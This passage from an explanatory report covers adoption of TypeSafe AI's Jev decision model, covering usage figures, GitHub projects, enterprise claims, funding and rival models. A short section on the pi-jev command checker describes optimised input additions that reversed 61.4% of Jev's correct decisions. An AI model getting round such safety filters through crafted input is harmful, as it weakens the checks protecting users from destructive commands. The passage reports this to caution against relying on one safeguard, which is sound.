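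Vercel has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to Jev, and its *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway* recommends the model to customers for classifying, routing and scoring. But Vercel also sells access to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1, so it has no obvious reason to favour Jev over them, though a record launch is good publicity for the gateway. Some press coverage went further than Vercel did. Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, reports the 13% correctly, but an alternative headline for the article says Jev beat GPT-5.6, which is true only of the share of teams that tried it on the first day.

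### Requests, tokens and money

Vercel wrote in September that the next test was whether the early adoption would last. Later figures suggest that it did for decision models as a group. *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that these models, including Jev's rivals, received more than a quarter of all requests on Vercel's gateway in October. It also cites a count by OpenRouter, another gateway, of more than 1.5 billion queries to TypeSafe's models in one week in November.

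Jev's usage looks larger when measured in requests than in tokens, because its requests are short and a program may send one at every step of a loop. Requests in the Bonn study averaged between 559 and 765 tokens, depending on the task. At those lengths, 1.5 billion requests would contain 0.84 to 1.15 trillion tokens and cost customers $35,000 to $48,000 at TypeSafe's list price.

Jev uses too few tokens to place high in a ranking by tokens. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed no TypeSafe model in the top ten for the day, week or month in early December. The tenth-placed model for the week processed 3.72 trillion tokens, and the leader, a DeepSeek model, processed 77.8 trillion. At 1.5 billion requests a week, Jev would need about 2,500 tokens per request to reach tenth place. The ranking may also leave out models that write no text, so Jev's absence is not evidence that its use has fallen.

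The share of spending is probably smaller still. Even among ordinary language models, volume and spending can be far apart. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that models with downloadable weights processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. For a rough idea of the gap with decision models, suppose that 25 of every 100 requests go to Jev at $0.00003 each and the other 75 go to language models at one cent each. Jev then has a quarter of the requests and a thousandth of the spending:

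(25 × $0.00003) ÷ (25 × $0.00003 + 75 × $0.01) ≈ 0.001

TypeSafe said in October that Jev was processing several trillion tokens a day, a much larger figure, 潘 reports. If so, OpenRouter carries only a small part of the traffic, and outsiders cannot check the rest. TypeSafe also claims that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev, but like Vercel's 13%, that figure doesn't measure how much Jev is used.

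These figures don't measure how many of the teams from the first day still use Jev. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models on Vercel's gateway, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. If that means a typical model loses half its traffic every six weeks, it keeps only a quarter after twelve weeks, which for Jev is December 9. Jev may not follow this pattern, because there were few models of its kind to switch to at first. A developer who moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 might also count as having left a model, despite still being TypeSafe's customer.

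### 2,170 projects on GitHub

GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, has better evidence of what developers built with Jev. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) searched GitHub for keywords related to Jev and for code that calls TypeSafe's service. An AI agent running GPT-6 Luna inspected each result and kept only projects whose public code or documentation clearly showed Jev doing a specific task. It labelled what each project was for and what Jev decided in it. A second agent reviewed the main decisions about which projects to include and the labels for each project's field. Disagreements between the two agents were resolved using the project's own files.

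This method found 2,170 projects as of September 22. Developers had created 1,865 of them in the week since the launch, and the other 305 were older projects that had added Jev.

The count is probably somewhat too high. The agents were supposed to exclude general-purpose connectors with no application of their own, but 175 projects are in the "SDKs & Tools" category, where such connectors would normally go. Both agents also ran the same model, so a mistake they both made would not show up as a disagreement.

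The table groups the projects by field. A star is a bookmark that GitHub users can give to a project they like.

| Field | Includes | Projects | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and expert tasks | Writing, dialogue, professional work | 387 | 31 |
| Search and memory | Classification, search, agents' memory | 381 | 37 |
| Software engineering | Code quality, development workflows | 308 | 15 |
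| Simulation and control | Games, robots | 252 | 8 |
| Routing and automation | Choosing models and tools, automating workflows | 250 | 364 |
| Infrastructure and other | SDKs, research, resources | 242 | 169 |
| Interface agents | Operating websites and apps | 175 | 271 |
| Safety and governance | Approvals, security, compliance | 175 | 44 |

No single use dominates. The largest of the 18 subcategories, games and simulation, has only 227 projects, or about a tenth of the total.

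The stars are much less evenly spread, but they are a poor measure of interest in Jev. The projects have about 220,000 stars in total, including 43,750 for the new ones. The 305 older projects therefore have about 176,000, or four fifths, and may have collected most of those before Jev existed. An established routing tool with 50,000 stars would raise its category's average even if nobody used its Jev feature. Ling and colleagues warn that stars measure interest in a whole project and that a few prominent projects may have many of them. They are less careful in describing growth as "sustained", since their data end a week after the launch.

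### What Jev decides in them

In 77% of the projects, developers use Jev to judge whether something has a certain property, such as whether a message is urgent. They use it to score or rank things in 52% and to choose an action in 31%, and many projects combine these uses. Choice appears in 81.0% of the projects, Noul in 72.2% and Score in 45.4%, and more than a third use all three.

Ling and colleagues describe seven projects in detail, based on their source code. One of them, Jev Ultrafast, uses Jev to operate a web browser. At each step, Jev chooses an operation, such as clicking or typing, and the button or field to use. The second choice depends on the first, but Jev answers the questions in a request separately. Each request therefore includes a question about which operation to perform and a question about the best target for each type of operation. If Jev chooses to click, the program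 uses the target for clicking and ignores the others. A small language model writes any text the browser needs to enter.

Fast Jev Compaction shortens the history that a coding agent carries from one step to the next. For each older tool call, such as a file search, it asks two Nouls: whether the agent still needs to remember the call, and whether it needs the full result. Depending on the answers, the program keeps both, keeps the call with a shortened result, or deletes both. The method only cuts text, so it avoids the errors that a language model can introduce when summarising the history.

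Another project, pi-jev, checks commands before a coding agent runs them. Jev estimates whether a command is destructive, whether it could leak data and whether it goes beyond what the user asked for, then scores the potential impact. By default, pi-jev only displays a warning and the command can still run. In a stricter mode, it asks the user before the command runs.

The default avoids interrupting people with false alarms, but it provides little protection when nobody is watching. The filter also has to read text that an attacker may have influenced. *Typed Decision Models* cites an experiment in which specially optimised additions to the input reversed 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions without changing the right answer, compared with 2.2% for a neutral addition. The experiment did not involve commands, but its result is a reason not to make Jev the only safeguard.

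A fourth project, jev-router, chooses which tier of language model handles each new request, so that easy requests go to cheaper models. The user can override the choice, and if Jev's answer is missing or invalid, the program stays with the current model. The savings are uncertain. *Typed Decision Models* found one study of routing for coding agents. It reported a 13.8% cost reduction, but the researchers simulated that figure from list prices.

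The program tax-doc-classifier identifies the pages of American tax returns. Some forms need two Choices, one for the family of forms and one for the exact schedule, and the program reports the lower of the two confidences. This can overstate the chance that both Choices are right. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so a developer should set the confidence threshold by checking complete results.

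In TypeSafe Mario, Jev plays a video game. The program reads positions and speeds from the game's memory and has Jev choose among a few fixed moves, while ordinary code handles the timing. This suits Jev, which is bad at arithmetic. The remaining project, Jev Review, flags risky code changes and directs a human reviewer to the relevant lines.

### How many are working products

Ling and colleagues counted a project if its code or documentation showed a concrete use of Jev, whether or not anyone had run it, so their data cannot show how many were working products. The seven descriptions cover what the code is meant to do, but not how well it did it. Since 86% of the projects were at most a week old, many were probably experiments.

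The 305 older projects are the most likely to have put Jev into software that people already used. Even in these projects, Jev may be an optional feature that few users turn on. But the study misses a lot of serious use because it covers only public code. It would count a weekend experiment with clear documentation but not a company that routes all its support tickets through Jev in private software.

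## The claim that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev

The main public claim about Jev's use in large companies comes from TypeSafe AI itself, which wrote on October 9, 2026, in the post announcing its $870 million funding round, that "a third of the Fortune 500 are getting their Jev on". A third of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's yearly list of the American companies with the highest revenue, is about 167 companies. At the time, Jev had been out for 24 days and TypeSafe had just over 20 employees.

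Two lower figures appeared the same day. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the round, said 25% of the Fortune 500, or 125 companies, had integrated Jev. A post on X said 29.4%, or 147 companies, "showed up". Nobody has published a list of the companies or a method for counting them, and TypeSafe declined to name any customers, 潘 reports.

### What the wording allows

The joking phrase "getting their Jev on" could describe almost any contact with the product. "Showed up" is nearly as vague, since it could mean only that a company's name appeared in a customer database. Integrating a model normally means connecting it to software, though that software could be a prototype.

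| What a company might have done | "Getting their Jev on" | "Showed up" | Integrated Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee opened an account with a work email address | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| An employee sent a few test requests | Fits | Fits | Fits only if they came from company software |
| The company signed a paid contract | Fits | Fits | Does not fit without a working connection |
| A live product or internal system relies on Jev | Fits | Fits | Fits |

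The three numbers could therefore all be correct. For example, 167 companies might have had at least one account, 147 of them might have sent requests, and 125 might have connected Jev to a program. The counts could also come from different days, because investors usually see a company's figures before a round closes. Or TypeSafe may have rounded up from 147, though a third of the Fortune 500 is about 167 companies, 20 more than that.

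Some uses are hard to assign to a company. A count based on email addresses would miss employees who sign up with a personal address, and might miss those who reach Jev through a gateway such as Vercel's. A broader count could include companies that only buy software from a supplier that uses Jev.

The press stated the claim more strongly than TypeSafe had. Deutscher wrote on the day of the announcement that about a third of the Fortune 500 had "already" adopted Jev, without attributing this to TypeSafe. 潘 attributes the claim to the company but also uses a Chinese verb meaning "adopt". Most readers would take this to mean that these companies had decided to use Jev, which the wording in TypeSafe's post does not establish.

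### Why trials are the likeliest explanation

An earlier count by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes it unlikely that TypeSafe's third refers to full deployments. *where enterprises are actually adopting ai* combined private data from leading startups that sell AI to businesses, and put the share of the Fortune 500 with "real enterprise AI deployments" at almost one-third, just over three years after ChatGPT launched. That method may miss some deployments, but if TypeSafe were counting the same thing, Jev alone would have reached about as many of these companies in 24 days as those startups together had in three years.

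The figure is also unlikely to be based on negotiated contracts. TypeSafe, with a staff of about 20, would have had to sign about seven a day to reach 167 between September 15 and October 9. Large companies often take months to approve a new supplier. Some may have signed, since TypeSafe's website has an enterprise page and a sales contact, but the funding post still lists "all the enterprise features you've been asking us for" as future work.

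It takes very few sign-ups to reach a third. Suppose each of the 500 companies has 1,000 software developers, and each developer has a 1 in 2,500 chance of opening an account with a work address. The chance that a company has at least one account is then:

1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.33

On average, only 200 of the 500,000 developers would have signed up. In reality, many sign-ups would come from the same few technology companies, so reaching 167 companies would take more than 200 sign-ups. But TypeSafe reported over a million users, and 200 is 0.02% of a million.

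Vercel found that nearly 13% of its paid teams tried Jev within a day, which also makes widespread trials plausible. If a large company had three teams, each with an independent 13% chance of trying Jev, the chance that at least one did would be 34% (1 − 0.87³). Many large companies have far more than three software teams. However, Vercel's customers are probably quicker than most to try new tools, and Shao describes Jev's early adopters as "quick to experiment".

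A third looks low if a single account was enough for a company to count. If 1% of a million users had work addresses at Fortune 500 companies, that would be 10,000 users, or an average of 20 per company. Unless they were heavily concentrated in some companies, far more than a third of the companies would have at least one user. So either very few users signed up from these companies, or TypeSafe set a stricter condition, such as a minimum number of requests.

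The 125 integrations are believable too, if small ones count. The developer paddo connected Jev to Pricogni's product data in one evening with about 150 lines of code, and the software stored the verdicts without acting on them. An employee at a large company could do the same without the company deciding to use Jev.

### Workday and other named users

Few large companies are publicly known to use Jev. One is Workday, which makes personnel and finance software. According to the *TypeSafe AI* page on Simplify, a jobs site, Workday uses Jev to assemble parts of a user interface in under half a second.

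Language models can generate an interface by writing the code or layout for each screen, but Joel Hellermark, Workday's chief AI officer, called this "quite slow". Workday instead gives Jev a catalogue of ready-made components, and Jev picks one and returns the probabilities. The catalogue can have up to 255 entries, the most that a Choice accepts. If an employee asked how much holiday they had left, the options might include a calendar, a table of past requests and a box showing the balance. Ordinary code would then fill the chosen component with the employee's data.

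This use of Jev is sensible because the options are known in advance, the user is waiting, and a poor choice usually does little harm, since the user can ask again. Half a second is also realistic, given response times in outside tests. Simplify cites independent tests in which Jev was 81% accurate, but accuracy varies so much between tasks that this figure is weak evidence of how often Workday's users see the right component.

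Workday's example is more informative than a company's inclusion in TypeSafe's total, because it gives a specific decision and the reason for using Jev to make it. It doesn't show how many people use the feature or how often Jev chooses well.

Other companies have connected Jev to their services without necessarily using it for their own work. Vercel and Netlify sell access to it, and classifier.dev offers a service that runs on it. Deutscher mentions rating security alerts by severity and support tickets by urgency as examples of what a developer could set up, not as uses by a named customer.

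### A million users and trillions of tokens

Bloomberg's figure of more than a million users within days, relayed by 潘, also lacks a definition of "user". It could include anyone who registered, only those who sent at least one request, or people who used another company's product that includes Jev. A single Workday feature could add thousands of people in that last group, most of whom would never have heard of Jev.

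TypeSafe also told reporters that Jev was processing trillions of tokens a day. Token counts measure activity better than user counts do, because abandoned accounts use no tokens. But the figure could be an average or the total for the busiest day, and it could include TypeSafe's own tests. It also depends on whether TypeSafe counts a text shared by many questions once or once per question.

Users may not have paid for the tokens either. If each of the million users had received TypeSafe's $5 sign-up credit, the credits would cover 120 trillion tokens, or 40 days of use at three trillion a day. Most people probably used only a small part of their credit, but the volume alone doesn't show how much customers were spending.

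Demand was at least large enough to strain a small company. 潘 reports that TypeSafe used Modal Labs, which runs AI models for other businesses, to help it cope with the surge after the launch.

### Millions of dollars saved

TypeSafe's third claim is that it has saved customers "millions of dollars in production already". "In production" is stronger than anything in the Fortune 500 claim, because it means live systems were using Jev. But in the post, TypeSafe doesn't identify the customers, say how many there were or explain what they would have spent without Jev.

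The model that Jev replaces can greatly change how much use it takes to save $2 million. At the fees in Li, Miao and colleagues' judging study, customers who replaced GPT-6 Astra with Jev would save that amount after about 165 million judgments. At the costs in Ibrahim and Zaki's study of text labelling, customers who replaced the open model Gemma 4 31B would need to label about 71 billion items to save as much.

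If TypeSafe's token figure is right, the savings claim is surprisingly modest. Three trillion tokens would cover about 2.9 billion judgments of the length in Li, Miao and colleagues' study. If every judgment had replaced a call to GPT-6 Astra, customers would have saved about $35 million in one day. TypeSafe claims only "millions" in total, so most of the traffic probably did not replace calls to expensive models. Some would have replaced calls to cheaper models, and the rest would have been experiments or decisions that nobody would have paid a language model to make. Almeida predicted growth in such decisions when he named the model after the Jevons paradox. TypeSafe may also have counted savings for only a few customers.

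A company that switches to Jev can save less than the drop in its bill, because it may have to label examples, set new thresholds and correct additional mistakes. In work such as reviewing contracts, those mistakes can cost more than the lower fee saves.

### The round and Casado's reasons for investing

Investors were interested before any of these figures came out. In late September, The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported that TypeSafe had begun talks about raising $1 billion or more. It ended up raising $870 million, almost 22 times its seed round. Sequoia Capital, the existing investor DCVC and a group of individual investors joined Andreessen Horowitz in the round, and Andreessen Horowitz general partner Martin Casado took a seat on TypeSafe's board.

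Investors in the round valued TypeSafe at $7.5 billion. They bought 11.6% of the company if that valuation includes the new money, or 10.4% if it doesn't.

Current sales can explain only a small part of that price. TypeSafe says it makes a profit after operating costs, but it declined to disclose its revenue. At the list price, three trillion tokens a day would bring in $126,000 a day, or about $46 million a year, and the valuation is 163 times that. At the one trillion tokens a day in 杨's headline, the valuation would be nearly 500 times annual revenue. Free credits would lower revenue further. The investors are therefore paying mainly for expected growth, so the number of large companies that become regular customers matters far more than the number that had tried Jev by October.

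According to 潘, Casado justified the investment by saying that Jev fit a gap in the industry. He said developers kept telling him they had always wanted to build this kind of thing but had been doing it badly. This gives a reason for the fast uptake other than the launch video, since developers with an existing classification task could try Jev on it the same day.

He also compared TypeSafe with Cursor, an AI programming tool in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested early and repeatedly. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026. In Casado's view, Cursor made programming easier and so led people to create more software, while TypeSafe will help developers build better software at lower cost. Both companies sell to developers, who can start using a tool without waiting for their employer to choose it. That would help explain how Jev could reach so many large companies so quickly, and why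 its presence there is weak evidence of what those companies will eventually buy.

The comparison with Cursor is weaker on whether customers will stay. A programmer works inside Cursor all day, whereas programs call Jev in the background, and a developer can replace it by changing a small amount of code. Testing the replacement and choosing new thresholds is harder, because two models can give different probabilities to the same answer. That work might keep a company with a live system from leaving, but it wouldn't deter someone who had only tried Jev for an afternoon.

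TypeSafe plans to spend the money on staff, computing power and wider deployment. It has also promised developers more "machine-native models", its term for models built for software to use. a16z lists a podcast in which Casado and Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, ask Almeida the question from his launch post: if AI is so capable, where is all the automation? OpenAI had started selling its own product aimed at the same problem three days before TypeSafe announced the round.

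## Rival models from OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft

Amazon and Cloudflare, which runs a global network for websites and applications, both released rivals to Jev on October 1, 2026, sixteen days after its launch. OpenAI followed on October 6 and Microsoft on October 9, the day TypeSafe announced its $870 million funding round.

### Amazon's Strands Decider

Amazon's Strands Decider 2B began when Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), saw Jev and tried to build a version himself, according to *Amazon випускає власний клон Jev, оскільки моделі прийняття рішень заполонили мережу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. His model briefly led JevBench among models of its size. Other Amazon engineers then refined it before AWS released it. AWS had picked TypeSafe for its accelerator two years earlier.

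Strands Decider 2B is built on Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. Anyone can download Amazon's model, and it is small enough to run on a developer's own computer. In *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026), Amazon recommends it for experiments and local development. Brooker told TechCrunch that such models suit the point in a workflow where a program must decide what to do next.

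Amazon's model was inspired by Jev, but Amazon left Jev out of the comparison chart it published at launch.

In November, Amazon reported that two of its engineers had replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider in one of the world's biggest internal ticketing systems, according to Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026). The ticketing team reported a 98% cut in labelling costs, according to Faisal's *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (2026).

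That is good evidence that decision models can save money on tickets like Priya N.'s, but it doesn't show that Amazon's model is cheaper than Jev. In TypeSafe's own workflows, Jev cost about 294 times less than the newer Sonnet 5, a saving of 99.7%. The workloads differ, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the models. They mainly show how much a company can save when it stops using an expensive language model for this work.

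Version 2, announced on November 23, is a family of five models built on Google's Gemma 4. AWS released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. The smallest can run on an ordinary processor. The models accept up to 255 options, the same limit as a Choice in Jev.

### Cloudflare's Clef

Cloudflare released two models, Clef and the faster Clef-flash. Developers can run them on Cloudflare's servers or download them under the same Apache licence. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) also announced a service for fine-tuning decision models on a developer's own data, which TypeSafe did not offer for Jev at launch.

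Clef has 27 billion parameters and accepts text, structured data and up to four images, according to CodeReport Global's *Cloudflare Clef Decision Models* (2026). Its limit of 65,536 tokens is twice Jev's original limit for the state and a question. Its question types are choice, score and noul, the word TypeSafe coined for a yes-or-no question.

The model card for Cloudflare's *clef* lists Qwen3.8 as the starting point. Given the size, this is probably Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that the Bonn researchers compared with Jev. If so, Cloudflare started with a model that was already about as well calibrated as Jev on average in the Bonn tests.

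Cloudflare reported a median response time of 209 milliseconds for its Clef model and 524 for Jev. It also reported that Clef placed first on the Jev Decision Index, a ranking of decision models. Blanco (2026), in *Cloudflare lanza Clef, su modelo de decisión open source*, warns readers to treat these results as Cloudflare's own benchmarks.

The speed figures need particular care because most outside tests measured a median below 524 milliseconds for Jev, and the lowest medians were below 209. In another of Cloudflare's tests, which didn't include Jev, Clef sorted internet domains in 2.2 seconds, while gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI language model, took 4.7 seconds.

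### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI announced its Decisions API at its developer conference on September 29, two weeks after Jev's launch, and opened the beta a week later. An OpenAI employee said that Jev had inspired the product and that the company had had no plans for it four weeks earlier.

For the first version, OpenAI used GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced model it had released on September 22, without training it further. Shao points out that TypeSafe, by contrast, trained Jev specifically for this work. OpenAI offers three question types: predicate (a Noul under another name), choice and score.

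Unlike Jev at the time, OpenAI's service accepted images from the start. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) submitted a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. He found the interface "*very* similar to Jev" and had GPT-6 Astra write a connector for it, using his earlier Jev connector as a guide.

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The table compares OpenAI's price with Jev's for a million requests of 630 tokens each, a typical length in the Bonn study. It assumes that both companies count the same number of tokens in a text, which may not be exactly true.

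| Service | Calculation | Cost of a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 630 × $0.042 | $26.46 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 630 × $0.10 | $63.00 |
| OpenAI Decisions, with 400 tokens of each request cached | 230 × $0.10 + 400 × $0.01 | $27.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna writing a 54-token reply | 630 × $0.10 + 54 × $0.50 | $90.00 |

OpenAI's price is about 2.4 times Jev's if nothing is cached. The third row uses a discount that OpenAI introduced on October 22, when the service left beta. Under this discount, text that OpenAI has recently processed costs $0.01 per million tokens. A company could benefit if it sends the same instructions and team descriptions with every ticket. OpenAI would match Jev's price if about 406 of the 630 tokens were cached, leaving aside any storage charge or minimum length for caching.

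The last row shows what a developer already using Luna would save by switching to Decisions. Luna's ordinary input price is also $0.10 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), so the saving comes entirely from output, which normally costs $0.50 per million. The row uses a 54-token reply, the length at which the saving matches the 30% reported by Ramp, a finance-software company that uses Decisions to track its AI costs. With a five-token reply, the saving would be only about 4%.

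For these customers, speed is the bigger attraction. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) puts it at up to ten times that of Luna through the ordinary interface. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives results from five customers:

| Customer | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Routing insurance certificates | About 5 times faster, same accuracy on 30 cases |
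| Datadog | Rating the risk of an agent's commands | 40 times faster than frontier models, comparable accuracy |
| Ramp | Matching AI costs to the work done | 4 times faster and 30% cheaper than Luna |
| Sierra | Not specified | 3 times faster and 90% cheaper than its previous method |
| Speak | Language lessons by voice | Time to next action cut from 1.4 s to 0.13 s |

OpenAI chose these examples, and none of them tests OpenAI's service against Jev. Box's 30 cases are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points in accuracy. But the response times are competitive. Sierra reports that 95% of its requests finish in under 280 milliseconds, which is faster than Jev's median in many outside tests, though those tests used different workloads.

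OpenAI gained an advantage in voice applications on October 15, when it connected Decisions to GPT-Live, its model for spoken conversation. Speak's result depends on this feature, which lets an application act while the user is still talking. A language-learning program could judge a pronunciation or move to the next exercise without waiting for the learner to stop. OpenAI also doubled the number of questions allowed per request to 400 when the service left beta.

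Denney and DiGiuseppe found that GPT-6 Luna's label probabilities were worse calibrated than Jev's. Decisions could have the same weakness if it uses Luna without further training. However, Denney and DiGiuseppe obtained the probabilities through OpenAI's ordinary interface, and OpenAI may adjust them before Decisions returns them.

At these prices, even a small difference in accuracy matters more than the difference in fees. OpenAI costs $36.54 more than Jev for the million requests in the first table. If each misrouted ticket takes a dollar of staff time to correct, OpenAI would make up the difference by misrouting 37 fewer tickets than Jev.

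### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft came closest to offering a direct replacement for Jev. Requests to its model, Microsoft-Decision-1, have the same `state` and `questions` fields and the same three question types as requests to Jev, and both web addresses end in `/systemone`. A developer can reuse a request written for Jev after changing the address, the credentials and the model name, according to PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026). The guide also notes that Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention the confidence value that Jev returns, so code that relies on it might fail.

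The price was also the same, at $0.042 per million input tokens with free output. Microsoft built the model by further training Qwen3.5-9B on public datasets and synthetic data, and did not release the weights. The model accepted only text, up to 32,768 tokens.

*Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft's launch post, reports that the company's model was the most accurate in a comparison on 36 benchmarks kept out of its training. Jev was missing from the original chart, but Microsoft later added it to the accuracy and calibration results. Microsoft's model averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for Jev, and ranked third for calibration.

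The update covered only accuracy and calibration, so little can be inferred about Jev's relative speed from the claim that Microsoft's model was the fastest in the comparison. According to the launch post, Microsoft's model is 4.5 times faster than the open model Quyet-1.0-Large and 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's language models. Jev is also much faster than such language models.

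An outside test put Jev ahead. JevBench's October 10 results covered 14 decision models that were available online and about as cheap and fast as Jev. Microsoft's came seventh:

| Model | Microsoft's 36 benchmarks, accuracy | JevBench, capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 82.3% | 77.1 |
| OpenAI Decisions | – | 73.5 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 83.5% | 70.8 |

The two columns use different scales, but they rank Jev and Microsoft's model in opposite orders. Neither test is necessarily wrong. Microsoft selected its 36 benchmarks, and a different mix can easily reverse a 1.2-point lead. JevBench has its own mix, but Benchmark Heaven sells neither model and found a larger gap between them. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) considers independent evidence for Microsoft's claims limited and advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled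 data.

Microsoft replaced the model within six weeks. *Introducing Microsoft-Decision-1.1* (Microsoft, 2026) announced a version on November 18 that accepts images and is more than twice as fast as the first. Microsoft had planned to rebuild the model on its own systems or OpenAI's, but this version uses Google's Gemma 4. It averaged 78.8% on 102 benchmarks, which can't be compared with the earlier 83.5% because the tests differ.

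The standard price stayed at $0.042. Customers who want Microsoft to process their data in a particular region pay $0.046 in the United States and $0.050 in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. At the European rate, the million requests in the earlier example would cost $31.50, half what OpenAI charges without caching.

### How easily Jev can be copied

The interface was evidently easy to copy. Open imitations appeared within days, and four large companies had rivals on sale or available for download within 24 days. None needed to design a new kind of network. Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft started from Alibaba's open models, and OpenAI used a model it already had. Judging by the OpenAI employee's account of the timing, the company probably wasn't working on the idea before TypeSafe showed that developers wanted it.

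Because the formats match, a customer can also switch from TypeSafe to Microsoft with few code changes, and a developer can send the same requests to both and compare the answers. Companies that already buy computing from Amazon or Microsoft can try a decision model without adding TypeSafe as a supplier. Any advantage Jev had from being the first to offer this interface lasted about two weeks.

Even when the request is copied exactly, Microsoft's model can give the same ticket a different probability than Jev does, so a customer switching from Jev still has to choose new thresholds. TypeSafe's training work could still be worth paying for if it makes choosing thresholds easier or the answers better.

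The JevBench result somewhat supports this view. OpenAI's service comes from a larger company and costs more than twice as much as Jev, but it scored 3.6 points lower. One would expect such a gap if TypeSafe's training helped, though Jev and Luna differ in too many ways for the result to prove it.

Prices also suggest that competition was not yet forcing TypeSafe to charge less. Microsoft matched Jev's price in October and kept it in November, while OpenAI charged more. Open models put more pressure on TypeSafe, because a company with its own hardware can run Clef or Strands Decider without paying for each token. The risk is that the high-volume customers TypeSafe needs will build their own models, as Amazon did for its ticketing system.

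The imitations confirm that demand goes beyond developers' curiosity about a viral launch. Brooker said the need for such a tool had come up in conversations with AWS customers, whose automated workflows didn't always require a full language model. But Сизов notes that dozens of similar models raise doubts about how much any one of them is worth. The measurements showing Jev ahead date from October 10, before Microsoft and Amazon released the versions they were offering by the end of November.
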